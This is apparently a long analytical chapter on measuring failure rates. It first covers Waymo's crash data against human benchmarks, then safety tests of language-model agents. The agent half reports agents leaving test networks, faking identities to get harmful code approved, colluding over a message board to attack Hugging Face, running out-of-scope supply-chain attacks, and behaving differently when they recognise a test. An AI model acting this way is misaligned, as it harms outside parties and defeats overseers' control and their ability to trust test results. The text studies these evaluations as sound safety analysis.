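Driverless taxis provide a count of failures in ordinary use, which the earlier tests could not. Most of the public evidence comes from Waymo, owned by Alphabet, whose cars carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. The crash figures don't show how much of the driving comes from reinforcement learning, from imitating people or from hand-written rules, so they are not evidence for any one training method. They still matter because they are the largest public comparison of a learned agent with human drivers on real roads.

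### The record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its safety data hub compares the crashes on those miles with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from humans | Waymo, per million miles (95% interval) | Humans, per million miles |
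|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.032) | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 |

The counts are derived from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes, and the intervals are calculated with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses. The intervals for the reduction in crashes are 85% to 99% for crashes with serious injuries, 77% to 85% for crashes with airbag deployments, and 79% to 85% for crashes with any injury. They account only for chance variation in Waymo's own crash counts. Chance has little effect on the human crash rate because people drive billions of miles in these cities, but an error in that rate would shift all three results.

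### Building the human benchmark

Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, and its cars record almost every contact. A human driver's crash usually enters the official data only if somebody reports it to the police. Waymo therefore has to construct a comparable crash rate for human drivers, called the benchmark rate.

The human benchmark uses police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, limited to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes because a collision between two human drivers involves two cars from the human fleet, while a collision between a human driver and a Waymo car involves only one Waymo car. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashes with the human rate of 1.9 would make its cars look about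 75% worse, relative to humans, than they are.

The next step adjusts for where the cars drive. Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there, just as a test of expected use weights each condition. Suppose human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.5. A taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 6.5. Without the adjustment, it could be much safer than human drivers and still appear no better. The benchmark also changes when the fleet's mix of areas changes. The San Francisco injury benchmark fell from 7.25 to 6.71 per million miles between the March and June 2026 releases, presumably because Waymo drove more of its miles in quieter areas.

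Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Dividing by 0.68 would increase the rate by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo leaves the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks uncorrected, which probably favours the human drivers.

Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust the comparison for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. The comparison also covers only crashes in which the Waymo car was in traffic and made contact with something, because police data count human vehicles the same way. If a Waymo car stopped abruptly and two other cars collided while avoiding it, that crash would not count.

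### Which crashes became rarer

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of this comparison in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. As Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, summarises it, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injuries from single-vehicle crashes also fell significantly. (ADS stands for automated driving system.) Waymo now applies the same method to almost five times as many miles, with these results for the main types of injury crash:

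| Type of injury crash | Expected from humans | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and other drivers seem to cause most of them. Jang examined the more severe rear-end crashes involving automated cars from all American operators. For every 100 times another vehicle hit an automated car from behind, an automated car hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times. Among human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

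The residual failure rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles includes many crashes caused by other people's mistakes. Better training could reduce these crashes only to the extent that a car can avoid being hit. A developer looking for the agent's own failures would learn more from the 15 intersection crashes than from the 88 rear-end ones.

### Three serious crashes and an unknown number of deaths

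Judging by the city figures, two of the three serious crashes happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Los Angeles had none where human drivers would have had about ten, which is strong evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes. Atlanta's apparent 100% reduction is weak evidence, because a typical driver would also have had none about 30% of the time. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as expecting roughly 1.2 serious crashes from a typical driver over the distance its cars had covered there. Over the longer distance to June, the expected number is about 1.9, and the zero-failure bound still allows a rate 1.6 times the human one.

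The total number of serious crashes has stayed at three while the expected number has risen from about 38 in an earlier Waymo release to 50 in March and 58 in June. Part of this apparent improvement may be due to delay, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if police report it as serious, and classifies it as "unknown" until their report arrives. If three pending cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%, with an interval from 77% to 96%. The conclusion would still hold, but it rests on so few crashes that three more would double the count.

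Death rates are even harder to compare. Waymo counts fatal crashes as serious crashes and doesn't compare them separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result. At the 2013 national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would die over the distance Waymo has driven. If none of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about equal to the national death rate. If all three were fatal, the bound would be 2.9.

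The national rate is only a rough comparison because it includes freeways and counts people instead of vehicles. The formula Kalra and Paddock used implies that Waymo would need around 1.1 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that its cars cause half as many deaths. At 4 million miles a week, reaching that total would take another four years.

### Can injuries or near misses stand in for deaths?

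An evaluator who doesn't want to wait can split the fatal crash rate into two parts:

$$\lambda_{\text{death}} = \lambda_{\text{serious}} \times P(\text{death} \mid \text{serious crash})$$

where "serious" includes fatal. Waymo has cut the serious crash rate by about 95%. For its fatal crash rate to match that of human drivers, its serious crashes would have to be about 19 times as likely to kill. At the least favourable end of the 95% interval, they would still have to be almost seven times as likely.

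If human drivers have very roughly one death for every 20 serious crashes, a rate seven times as high would mean that about a third of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal. This seems unlikely for cars that mostly use slow streets. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human crashes. Serious injuries are therefore a fairly good substitute for deaths, though three is a small number on which to base any estimate.

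The milder the crashes, the less reliably they predict serious ones. A study by American insurers, described below, found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of any kind that a person would report to the police. Applying that reduction to the 58 expected serious crashes would predict about 19, six times as many as occurred. Here the milder crashes led to an overestimate, but they could lead to an underestimate for a system that rarely scrapes a bumper but occasionally fails to see a lorry. Minor contacts also make up much of the raw data. In 41% of the vehicle crashes that Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour.

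Minor events are attractive as evidence of safety because there are enough of them to estimate a rate. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, a 2020 Waymo paper, 6.1 million miles with trained drivers on board were enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of low-severity collisions. Waymo used these rates to track longer-term improvements.

A developer can sensibly use minor events to compare successive versions of one system. Estimating deaths from near misses is harder, because it requires knowing how often that kind of near miss ends in a death, and for a new system only actual deaths can reveal that rate. A near-miss count can also omit the worst failures. A car that fails to detect pedestrians may record nothing until it hits one, even though it would record a near miss if it detected a pedestrian late and braked hard.

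Waymo has also reconstructed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the mistakes that kill people now, but because the sample includes only human crashes, it leaves out crashes that no human driver would cause.

### Analyses from outside the company

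The most obvious objection to the record is that Waymo calculates it. Waymo replies that journals have reviewed its methods and that anyone can download its mileage, crash list and benchmark data. In its release notes (2025), Waymo also corrects earlier mistakes, including its failure to label eight injury crashes as such in a downloadable file. This openness makes errors easier to find, but an analysis that uses a different method answers the objection best.

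*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares automated and human crashes for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human total, whereas Teoh and colleagues remove from the automated total the crashes that a person would not have reported. They started with 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024, which described 977 separate incidents, and kept 736 that were actual crashes on public roads with the automation in use. For each one, they judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had had no expensive sensors or company name.

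The researchers answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 64 of these crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Allowing for chance in the count of 64, the reduction is between about 60% and 76%. Errors in the researchers' judgement could matter more than chance, but Waymo's rate would still have been 37% lower if they had missed half of the reportable crashes.

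The results agree less closely within cities, where the percentage can depend as much on the benchmark as on the cars. IIHS found the smallest clear reduction in San Francisco, 35%, where Waymo finds its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%. One likely reason is that California's police records, according to Waymo's release notes, omit many crashes that only damage property. This lowers the human rate that IIHS used but barely affects a comparison based on injuries. The IIHS analysis also doesn't adjust for Waymo's concentration in particular parts of the city.

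Even the IIHS study depends on the operators for its mileage and its descriptions of crashes. Jang used a language model to code such descriptions and found that they omit facts. The model labelled 46% of the crashes for which the operator named a police agency in the form as not reportable, because the description didn't mention the police. It also identified only seven of 26 crashes in which the contact data showed the automated car striking the other vehicle. Human readers may do better, but they can't code a fact that the operator left out of both the description and the form.

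Insurance claims avoid some of these problems because claimants have their own reasons to report a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper, describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers in general, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the comparison with Waymo, so the results are only partly independent, but the crash data come from a different source.

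### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human driver a "way too low" safety bar, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. The size of the gap helps here. If attentive drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to 64%, and they would need less than a fifth of the average rate to match its cars. Against human-driven cars with the latest safety equipment, the insurance comparison still found reductions of 86% and 90%. (Whether beating human drivers is sufficient is a question for the next section but one.)

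Waymo's software changes constantly, but its figures pool every version since 2020, so a bound on the pooled rate is weak evidence about software installed last week. Comparing successive data releases gives a rough check on recent versions. The March 2026 data release covered 220.6 million miles, with 0.71 injury crashes per million against a benchmark of 3.91, 0.30 airbag crashes against 1.68, and 0.01 serious crashes against 0.23. Subtracting the March totals from the June totals leaves about 27 injury crashes in the latest 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million. Late reports and a changing mix of cities may have lowered that number, but there is no sign that recent versions are worse. This comparison would reveal a gradual decline in safety over a quarter, but a rare fault in a new version might not appear for years.

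The record is weaker for new cities. Jacobs reports that Waymo operates in 11 cities, but the data hub compares only five areas. IIHS found a crash rate 4% above the human one in Austin, where Waymo had driven little by the end of 2024. With 21 million miles there, Waymo now finds 84% fewer injury crashes, so the early figure was probably due to chance or a problem in the first months. Snow and floods are also mostly missing from the record. None of the five areas has much snow, and Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended its Atlanta service when its cars could not handle floods. Suspending the service is the right response, but it means that the crash rate includes few miles in floods.

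The cars can ask remote staff for help in unusual situations. Waymo says that the staff provide information and that an outside audit found the arrangement in line with industry practice. The crash count is valid for driving with that help available, so the measured rate applies to the cars and staff together. If an operator cut the number of staff per car, the crash rate of the new arrangement would be unmeasured.

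Some critics want to know who was at fault, but Waymo counts every crash whatever the cause and leaves fault to the courts. Counting this way makes a car that other drivers often hit from behind look less safe, but it also prevents the company from excusing its own crashes. A car could still provoke rear-end crashes by braking without reason. Jang checked a related question, whether automated cars were unusually likely to be standing still when hit from behind. He saw no sign of this, since they were standing still in 52% of the rear-end crashes he examined, against 65% for human-driven cars. However, a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the other driver hits it.

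An empty taxi has nobody inside to injure, and 52% of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved an empty car. He found that 66% of reportable crashes injured someone when a human was driving, compared with 28% for all driverless cars and 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that deploy airbags have fallen as much as crashes that injure someone. The injury crash rate also depends on which miles an evaluator counts. If half of Waymo's miles were empty and an evaluator assigned all its injury crashes to the other half, the rate would be 1.35 per million miles with passengers, still 64% below the benchmark.

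### When one crash outweighs the average

Teoh and colleagues report that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, has opened an inquiry into a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone. The child's injuries were minor. One more injury crash changes Waymo's rate by about half of 1%, so the case barely affects the comparison with human drivers. Investigators instead want to know whether the car did something that every other car with the same software would also do near a school.

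Federal regulators collect crash reports mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, according to IIHS. Suppose a version of the software fails to recognise one kind of barrier and causes five slow collisions in 271 million miles. The fault wouldn't show up in the injury rate, but it would be worth correcting before a car hits such a barrier at high speed. A recall can therefore be justified even when the overall injury rate is low, so it isn't evidence that the rate is high.

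Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, is the clearest example of a single crash deciding whether a fleet could operate. In October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. *Waymo driverless million mile safety compare human*, a TechYes report from December 2023, says that the car dragged the pedestrian 20 feet and that Cruise allegedly withheld video of the incident from regulators and paused operations nationwide. Cruise faced fines of up to $1.5 million. Teoh and colleagues list this crash and one in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, as the two that were enough to shut down driverless programmes.

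Crash statistics alone could not have justified that outcome. By Waymo's current benchmark, human drivers in San Francisco have a serious crash about every 2.6 million miles, so one serious crash would be unremarkable for a fleet that had driven a few million miles. Cruise's overall crash record was not especially reassuring, however. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, a 2024 study of San Francisco crashes, found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, though each company had reported only about a million driverless miles or less.

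In this crash, another vehicle caused the first impact, but the Cruise car then moved with a person underneath it. The rest of the fleet might have done the same, which an average crash rate could not reveal. The alleged withholding of video also cast doubt on the company's other reports. An average could not reveal that problem either, because any driverless fleet's crash rate is calculated from such reports. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices, argues in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these cars by millions of miles of consistent data and not by one viral video. This works well for estimating how often a fleet crashes, provided regulators can trust the operator to report what happened.

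## Failure rates of language-model agents

Language-model agents carry out tasks on a computer by writing text and commands. Their failures have no obvious unit of exposure, whereas Waymo's crashes can be counted per mile. The clearest published figures also come from tests in which evaluators had switched off safeguards, so it takes some work to understand what the figures measure.

### How the agents learn and what to count

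A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on the text so far. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a command line or a web browser and adding the result of each command to the text. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and one attempt at a task is an episode.

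Developers first train the model to predict existing text. They then have it attempt tasks, such as fixing a bug, while an automatic check or another model grades each attempt. One common method makes several attempts at the same task and compares the reward $R_i$ of each with the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \bar R$$

Training then makes the tokens in attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those in the other attempts less probable. If two of eight attempts pass and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, each pass has an $A_i$ of 0.75. Suppose one of them passed by breaking into an off-limits system. If the grader checks only the final answer, training reinforces the break-in as strongly as the permitted solution. A penalty for harm helps only if the grader detects the harm. OpenAI reports that its work to make GPT-6 Astra behave as intended included work on the grading during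 reinforcement learning. The model was released in September 2026.

An evaluator can count failures per answer, per command, per task or per user. Suppose an agent does something forbidden once in 100,000 commands, issues 200 commands per task and performs 20 tasks a week for each user. If its failures are independent, it fails on 0.2% of tasks, and 3.9% of users see a failure in a given week. A million users would see about 40,000 failures a week.

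These units are less consistent than a mile. One task may take five commands and another 5,000, and an agent may be more likely to break rules on a task it can't otherwise finish. Doubling the time allowed for each run would probably raise the failure rate per run even if the agent stayed the same.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's August 2026 *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in which some agents left the test network and acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

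AISI made 122 runs with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. That is 8.2% of runs, with an exact 95% interval (two-sided) of 4.0% to 14.6%. The models differed a great deal:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
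| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The combined rate of 8.2% therefore depends on how often AISI ran each model. If it had run only Mythos 5, the rate would have been about 21%. Calculating a rate per action from the 19 actions would require the total number of actions in all 122 runs, and nearly all of those actions were presumably ordinary commands.

The test conditions were very different from ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous activity. According to OpenAI, the agents were instructed to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden item. The prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope.

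AISI acknowledges that it had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, an error in the prompt also implied that no permitted solution existed. The error can't explain every failure, because some agents broke the rules even with the correct instructions. Still, all of these conditions probably made failures more common, and AISI notes that the models are not commercially available in this configuration. Multiplying 8.2% by the number of tasks customers run would therefore not give a meaningful estimate of failures in commercial use.

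### Runs that influence one another

The exact intervals also assume that the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity, so the nine Mythos 5 runs may represent only a few independent failures.

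In a larger case earlier in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

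Treating the agents as separate trials gives a failure rate of 58%, with a 95% interval of about 55.5% to 61.1%. That precision is an illusion. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two agents, $n$ agents provide only as much information about the failure rate as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,200 agents and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to about ten. If the agents decide together, the correlation is close to 1 and the whole episode is a single trial. A second group with the same task might have launched no attack, or nearly every agent in it might have joined one.

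The same problem weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. If 1,200 isolated agents never fail, the upper bound on their failure rate is 0.25% at 95% confidence. But if the agents can communicate and one failure would spread to the rest, the evaluator has run only one trial, and at the same confidence level the upper bound on the chance that a group fails is 95%. She would need to test 59 separate groups without a failure to lower that bound to 5%. She could isolate the agents, but the result would then apply only to agents that are also isolated in deployment.

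Correlation between failures changes their timing but not their average number. An operator with an average of ten failures a day could see about ten every day, or none for ten weeks and then 700 at once. Most operators could probably handle the first pattern more easily, so they need to know more than the failure rate per agent to plan a response.

### A simulated attack in 29.2% of runs

AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time entirely in simulation and again with the model's classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an unrequested attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

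If AISI ran each model the same number of times, the smallest number of runs per model that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. With 48 runs each, the exact 95% confidence intervals would be 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol. Zero attacks in 48 runs by GPT-5.5 would also be compatible with a true attack rate of about 6%, so this result would be weak evidence that GPT-5.5 was safer than Sol.

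Small changes in the set-up affected the failure rate. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor might well have refused. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model proposed the attack after a summary of earlier failed attempts. If every run began that way, the test started from a point that ordinary tasks reach only after repeated failure.

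A deployment rate would need at least three factors:

$$p_{\text{use}} = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{attack} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail} \mid \text{attack})$$

AISI's 29.2% is an estimate of the middle factor for one kind of situation. Suppose one task in 100,000 resembles the test and the safeguards miss 1% of attacks. Attacks would then get past the safeguards in about three of every 100 million tasks, or roughly twice a week for an operator running ten million tasks a day. Neither assumed figure has been measured, and either could be wrong by a factor of 100. The attack rate and the safeguards' miss rate may also be linked, since an agent capable enough to carry out such an attack may be better at getting past safeguards.

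### When a model recognises the test

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its September results. The model may have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will look safer than it is. The results could also overstate the danger, because a model might attack more freely if it concludes that nobody real can be hurt.

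The size of the problem depends on the share $r$ of test runs in which the model recognises the test. If it fails in a share $f$ of all runs, its failure rate in the runs it did not recognise, $f_u$, must satisfy

$$\frac{f-r}{1-r} \;\le\; f_u \;\le\; \frac{f}{1-r}$$

with the lower limit set to zero if it comes out negative. For Astra's 29.2%, recognition in 20% of runs would put $f_u$ between 11.5% and 36.5%. Recognition in half of the runs would widen this to between 0% and 58.4%. A clean test also suffers. If a model passes 3,000 runs but recognised 90% of them as tests, only 300 runs bear on its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1%.

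AISI's results come with no public figure for $r$, which is hard to measure. An evaluator can count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test, but this gives only a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without writing about it. The problem seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which he describes as already highly aware, sometimes without saying so.

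Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. According to AISI's technical report on the July incident, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. An agent that treats a real system as part of an exercise may do harm it would otherwise have avoided.

Another test of the same two OpenAI models shows how far results can differ. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, gives the results, which reverse AISI's ranking:

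| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's scope test | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| AISI's simulated attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra may have recognised OpenAI's test as a trap. OpenAI may also have trained Astra against this kind of behaviour, in which case the improvement might not extend to AISI's scenario. Or the two tests may measure different things, since one counts any step out of scope and the other counts only completed attacks. The published percentages don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that neither test alone can serve as a general measure of how often Astra exceeds its authority.

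OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. Tasks drawn from real work are probably closer to ordinary use than a hacking exercise, although OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation here too. This is again a relative reduction without an absolute rate. If Sol had 540 flags, Astra would have had about 270, or one in 200 tasks. If Sol had 20, Astra would have had about 10, or one in 5,400.

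### Forecasting the worst query

All of these failures were common enough to measure by counting them. For behaviour that appears once in a million answers, researchers have developed methods that use the probabilities inside the model. A road test of a car can't provide such probabilities.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a query that gets a safe answer now may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. For each query, they measure the probability of the harmful answer, which can be far above zero for a few queries and tiny for the rest. They then look at how the probability for the worst query grows as the number of queries increases. If $Q(n)$ is the level that one query in $n$ exceeds, their model is

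$$\log(-\log Q(n)) = a - b\log n$$

The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extends the line to larger $n$. The exponent of the probability therefore shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a $10^{-6}$ probability of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a $10^{-4}$ probability. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast is $10^{-2.7}$ for 10,000 queries and $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1.7%, for 100,000. The riskiest query in 100,000 would then be about 170 times as likely to get a harmful answer as the riskiest in the test of 1,000.

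To check this, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the actual values. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries, were too low 72% of the time.

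The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method is therefore often useful but sometimes badly wrong, and a developer cannot tell in advance which it will be.

Most of these checks used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be computed directly from the model. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers, counted those that contained a key term, and correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or similar option in multiple-choice questions, though such answers may not match what an agent does when it has tools. The largest extrapolation was by a factor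 of 1,000, and in every experiment the later queries came from the same source as the test queries. The method doesn't account for real attackers, who adapt to the model.

### Making a model misbehave on purpose

A model can also produce a rare output in response to one fixed prompt, because it draws its tokens at random. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this happens by training a copy of the model to misbehave more often. It then samples from the altered copy and uses importance sampling to recover the original model's rate.

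The difficulty is finding a good altered copy. The event itself provides almost no training signal, since it hardly ever occurs, so Yang and colleagues use a related quantity that varies smoothly. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, for example, they suggest rewarding the delete command alone. At each step, they sample a batch of outputs $y$ and adjust the copy to increase the average of

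$$S(y) - \lambda R(y)$$

where $S$ is the related quantity and $R$ measures how far the copy's token probabilities have moved from the original's. Without $R$, the copy would settle on a few easy ways of producing the event and neglect the others. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the weights become too unequal, which it judges from the effective sample size, and lowers it when they are more even than necessary.

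The researchers tested this on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with outputs of up to 50 tokens. Most events were the appearance of a given token, with probabilities down to about one in a billion. Measuring a one-in-a-billion probability to within 10% by brute-force sampling would take about 100 billion outputs. Instead, they calculated reference values by adding up the probability that the model gives the token at each step until it first appears. Every ordinary output then contributes to the estimate, even if the token never occurs, and the standard errors for the rarest events were about 1%. For events where a classifier scored the text as profane, they counted ordinary samples.

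For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, about 1,100 samples from an altered copy of GPT-2 were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Training each copy took another 38,400 outputs, but the method was still at least 800 times more efficient overall. With only 128 samples, 95% of estimates were within about a factor of 15, across events with probabilities as low as one in a billion.

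The method saves less computing on more complicated events. When three tokens had to appear in any order, it reduced computing by at most 11-fold, and for one common event it needed well over 100 times as much computing as plain sampling. Errors were also larger on Gemma-2, the bigger of the two models.

The method also has the weakness shown in the low-sun example. If the related quantity steers the copy away from one way of failing, the estimate will usually be too low, even though the weights will look fine. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights can't show whether the sampling missed any paths. They also have not tested the method on real agent failures, for which no reliable reference rates exist.

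### A cascade through the judge's hidden states

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapts multilevel splitting. In the earlier car example, this method multiplied the probabilities of coming ever closer to an obstacle. Closeness to a harmful answer has no obvious measure, so SCARCE scores each case by how close its internal representation in a neural network is to those of known failures. It keeps the highest-scoring 10%, generates variations of them and repeats the process.

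The researchers first checked SCARCE against brute force on an image classifier, applying a million random disturbances to each of 100 images. Brute force gave an average rate of wrong labels of 0.4026%. The best versions of SCARCE gave between 0.4016% and 0.4031%, while a conventional splitting method gave 0.96%. The match is close, but plain sampling can easily measure a rate of 0.4%.

They then estimated how often a language model gives a forbidden answer when a small share $\eta$ of its users are attackers. Automated attacks on the model succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker and 10% of attacks succeed, the overall rate is one in 10,000. This rate is low mainly because the researchers assume that attackers are rare. The experiment therefore doesn't show that SCARCE can find a failure that attacks almost never produce.

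SCARCE's score marks a region $A$ that only partly matches the true failures $T$, so the researchers correct for the mismatch:

$$P(T) = P(A) \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of marked cases that are true failures, and recall is the share of true failures that are marked. The corrected estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about ±28%, so the true error could be much larger. On a different style of attack, the old correction gave an error of about 42%, which fell to 2.9% after the researchers measured precision and recall again. An evaluator facing an unknown kind of failure has no labelled examples for measuring precision or recall.

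SCARCE also comes with a mathematical guarantee that is easy to misread. Under its assumptions, the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$P\big(\hat P \ge P/\delta\big) \le \delta$$

With $\delta$ = 5%, there is at most a 5% chance that the estimate is at least 20 times the true failure rate. Wang and colleagues call this an upper envelope, but it limits overestimates of the failure rate. It does not protect against underestimates, which is the protection someone needs when deciding whether to release a model.

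### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Those tests are the only measurements publicly known to have influenced the decision. Punto Informatico links the decision to the kind of conduct that AISI observed, but AISI's 29.2% figure describes the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

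The reports don't give the share of runs in which GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its scope, so "not reliably" could mean one violation in ten runs or one in 10,000. They also omit the number of runs, the severity of the violations and whether the usual safeguards were on. They don't give an acceptance threshold or the confidence level at which a model would have to meet it.

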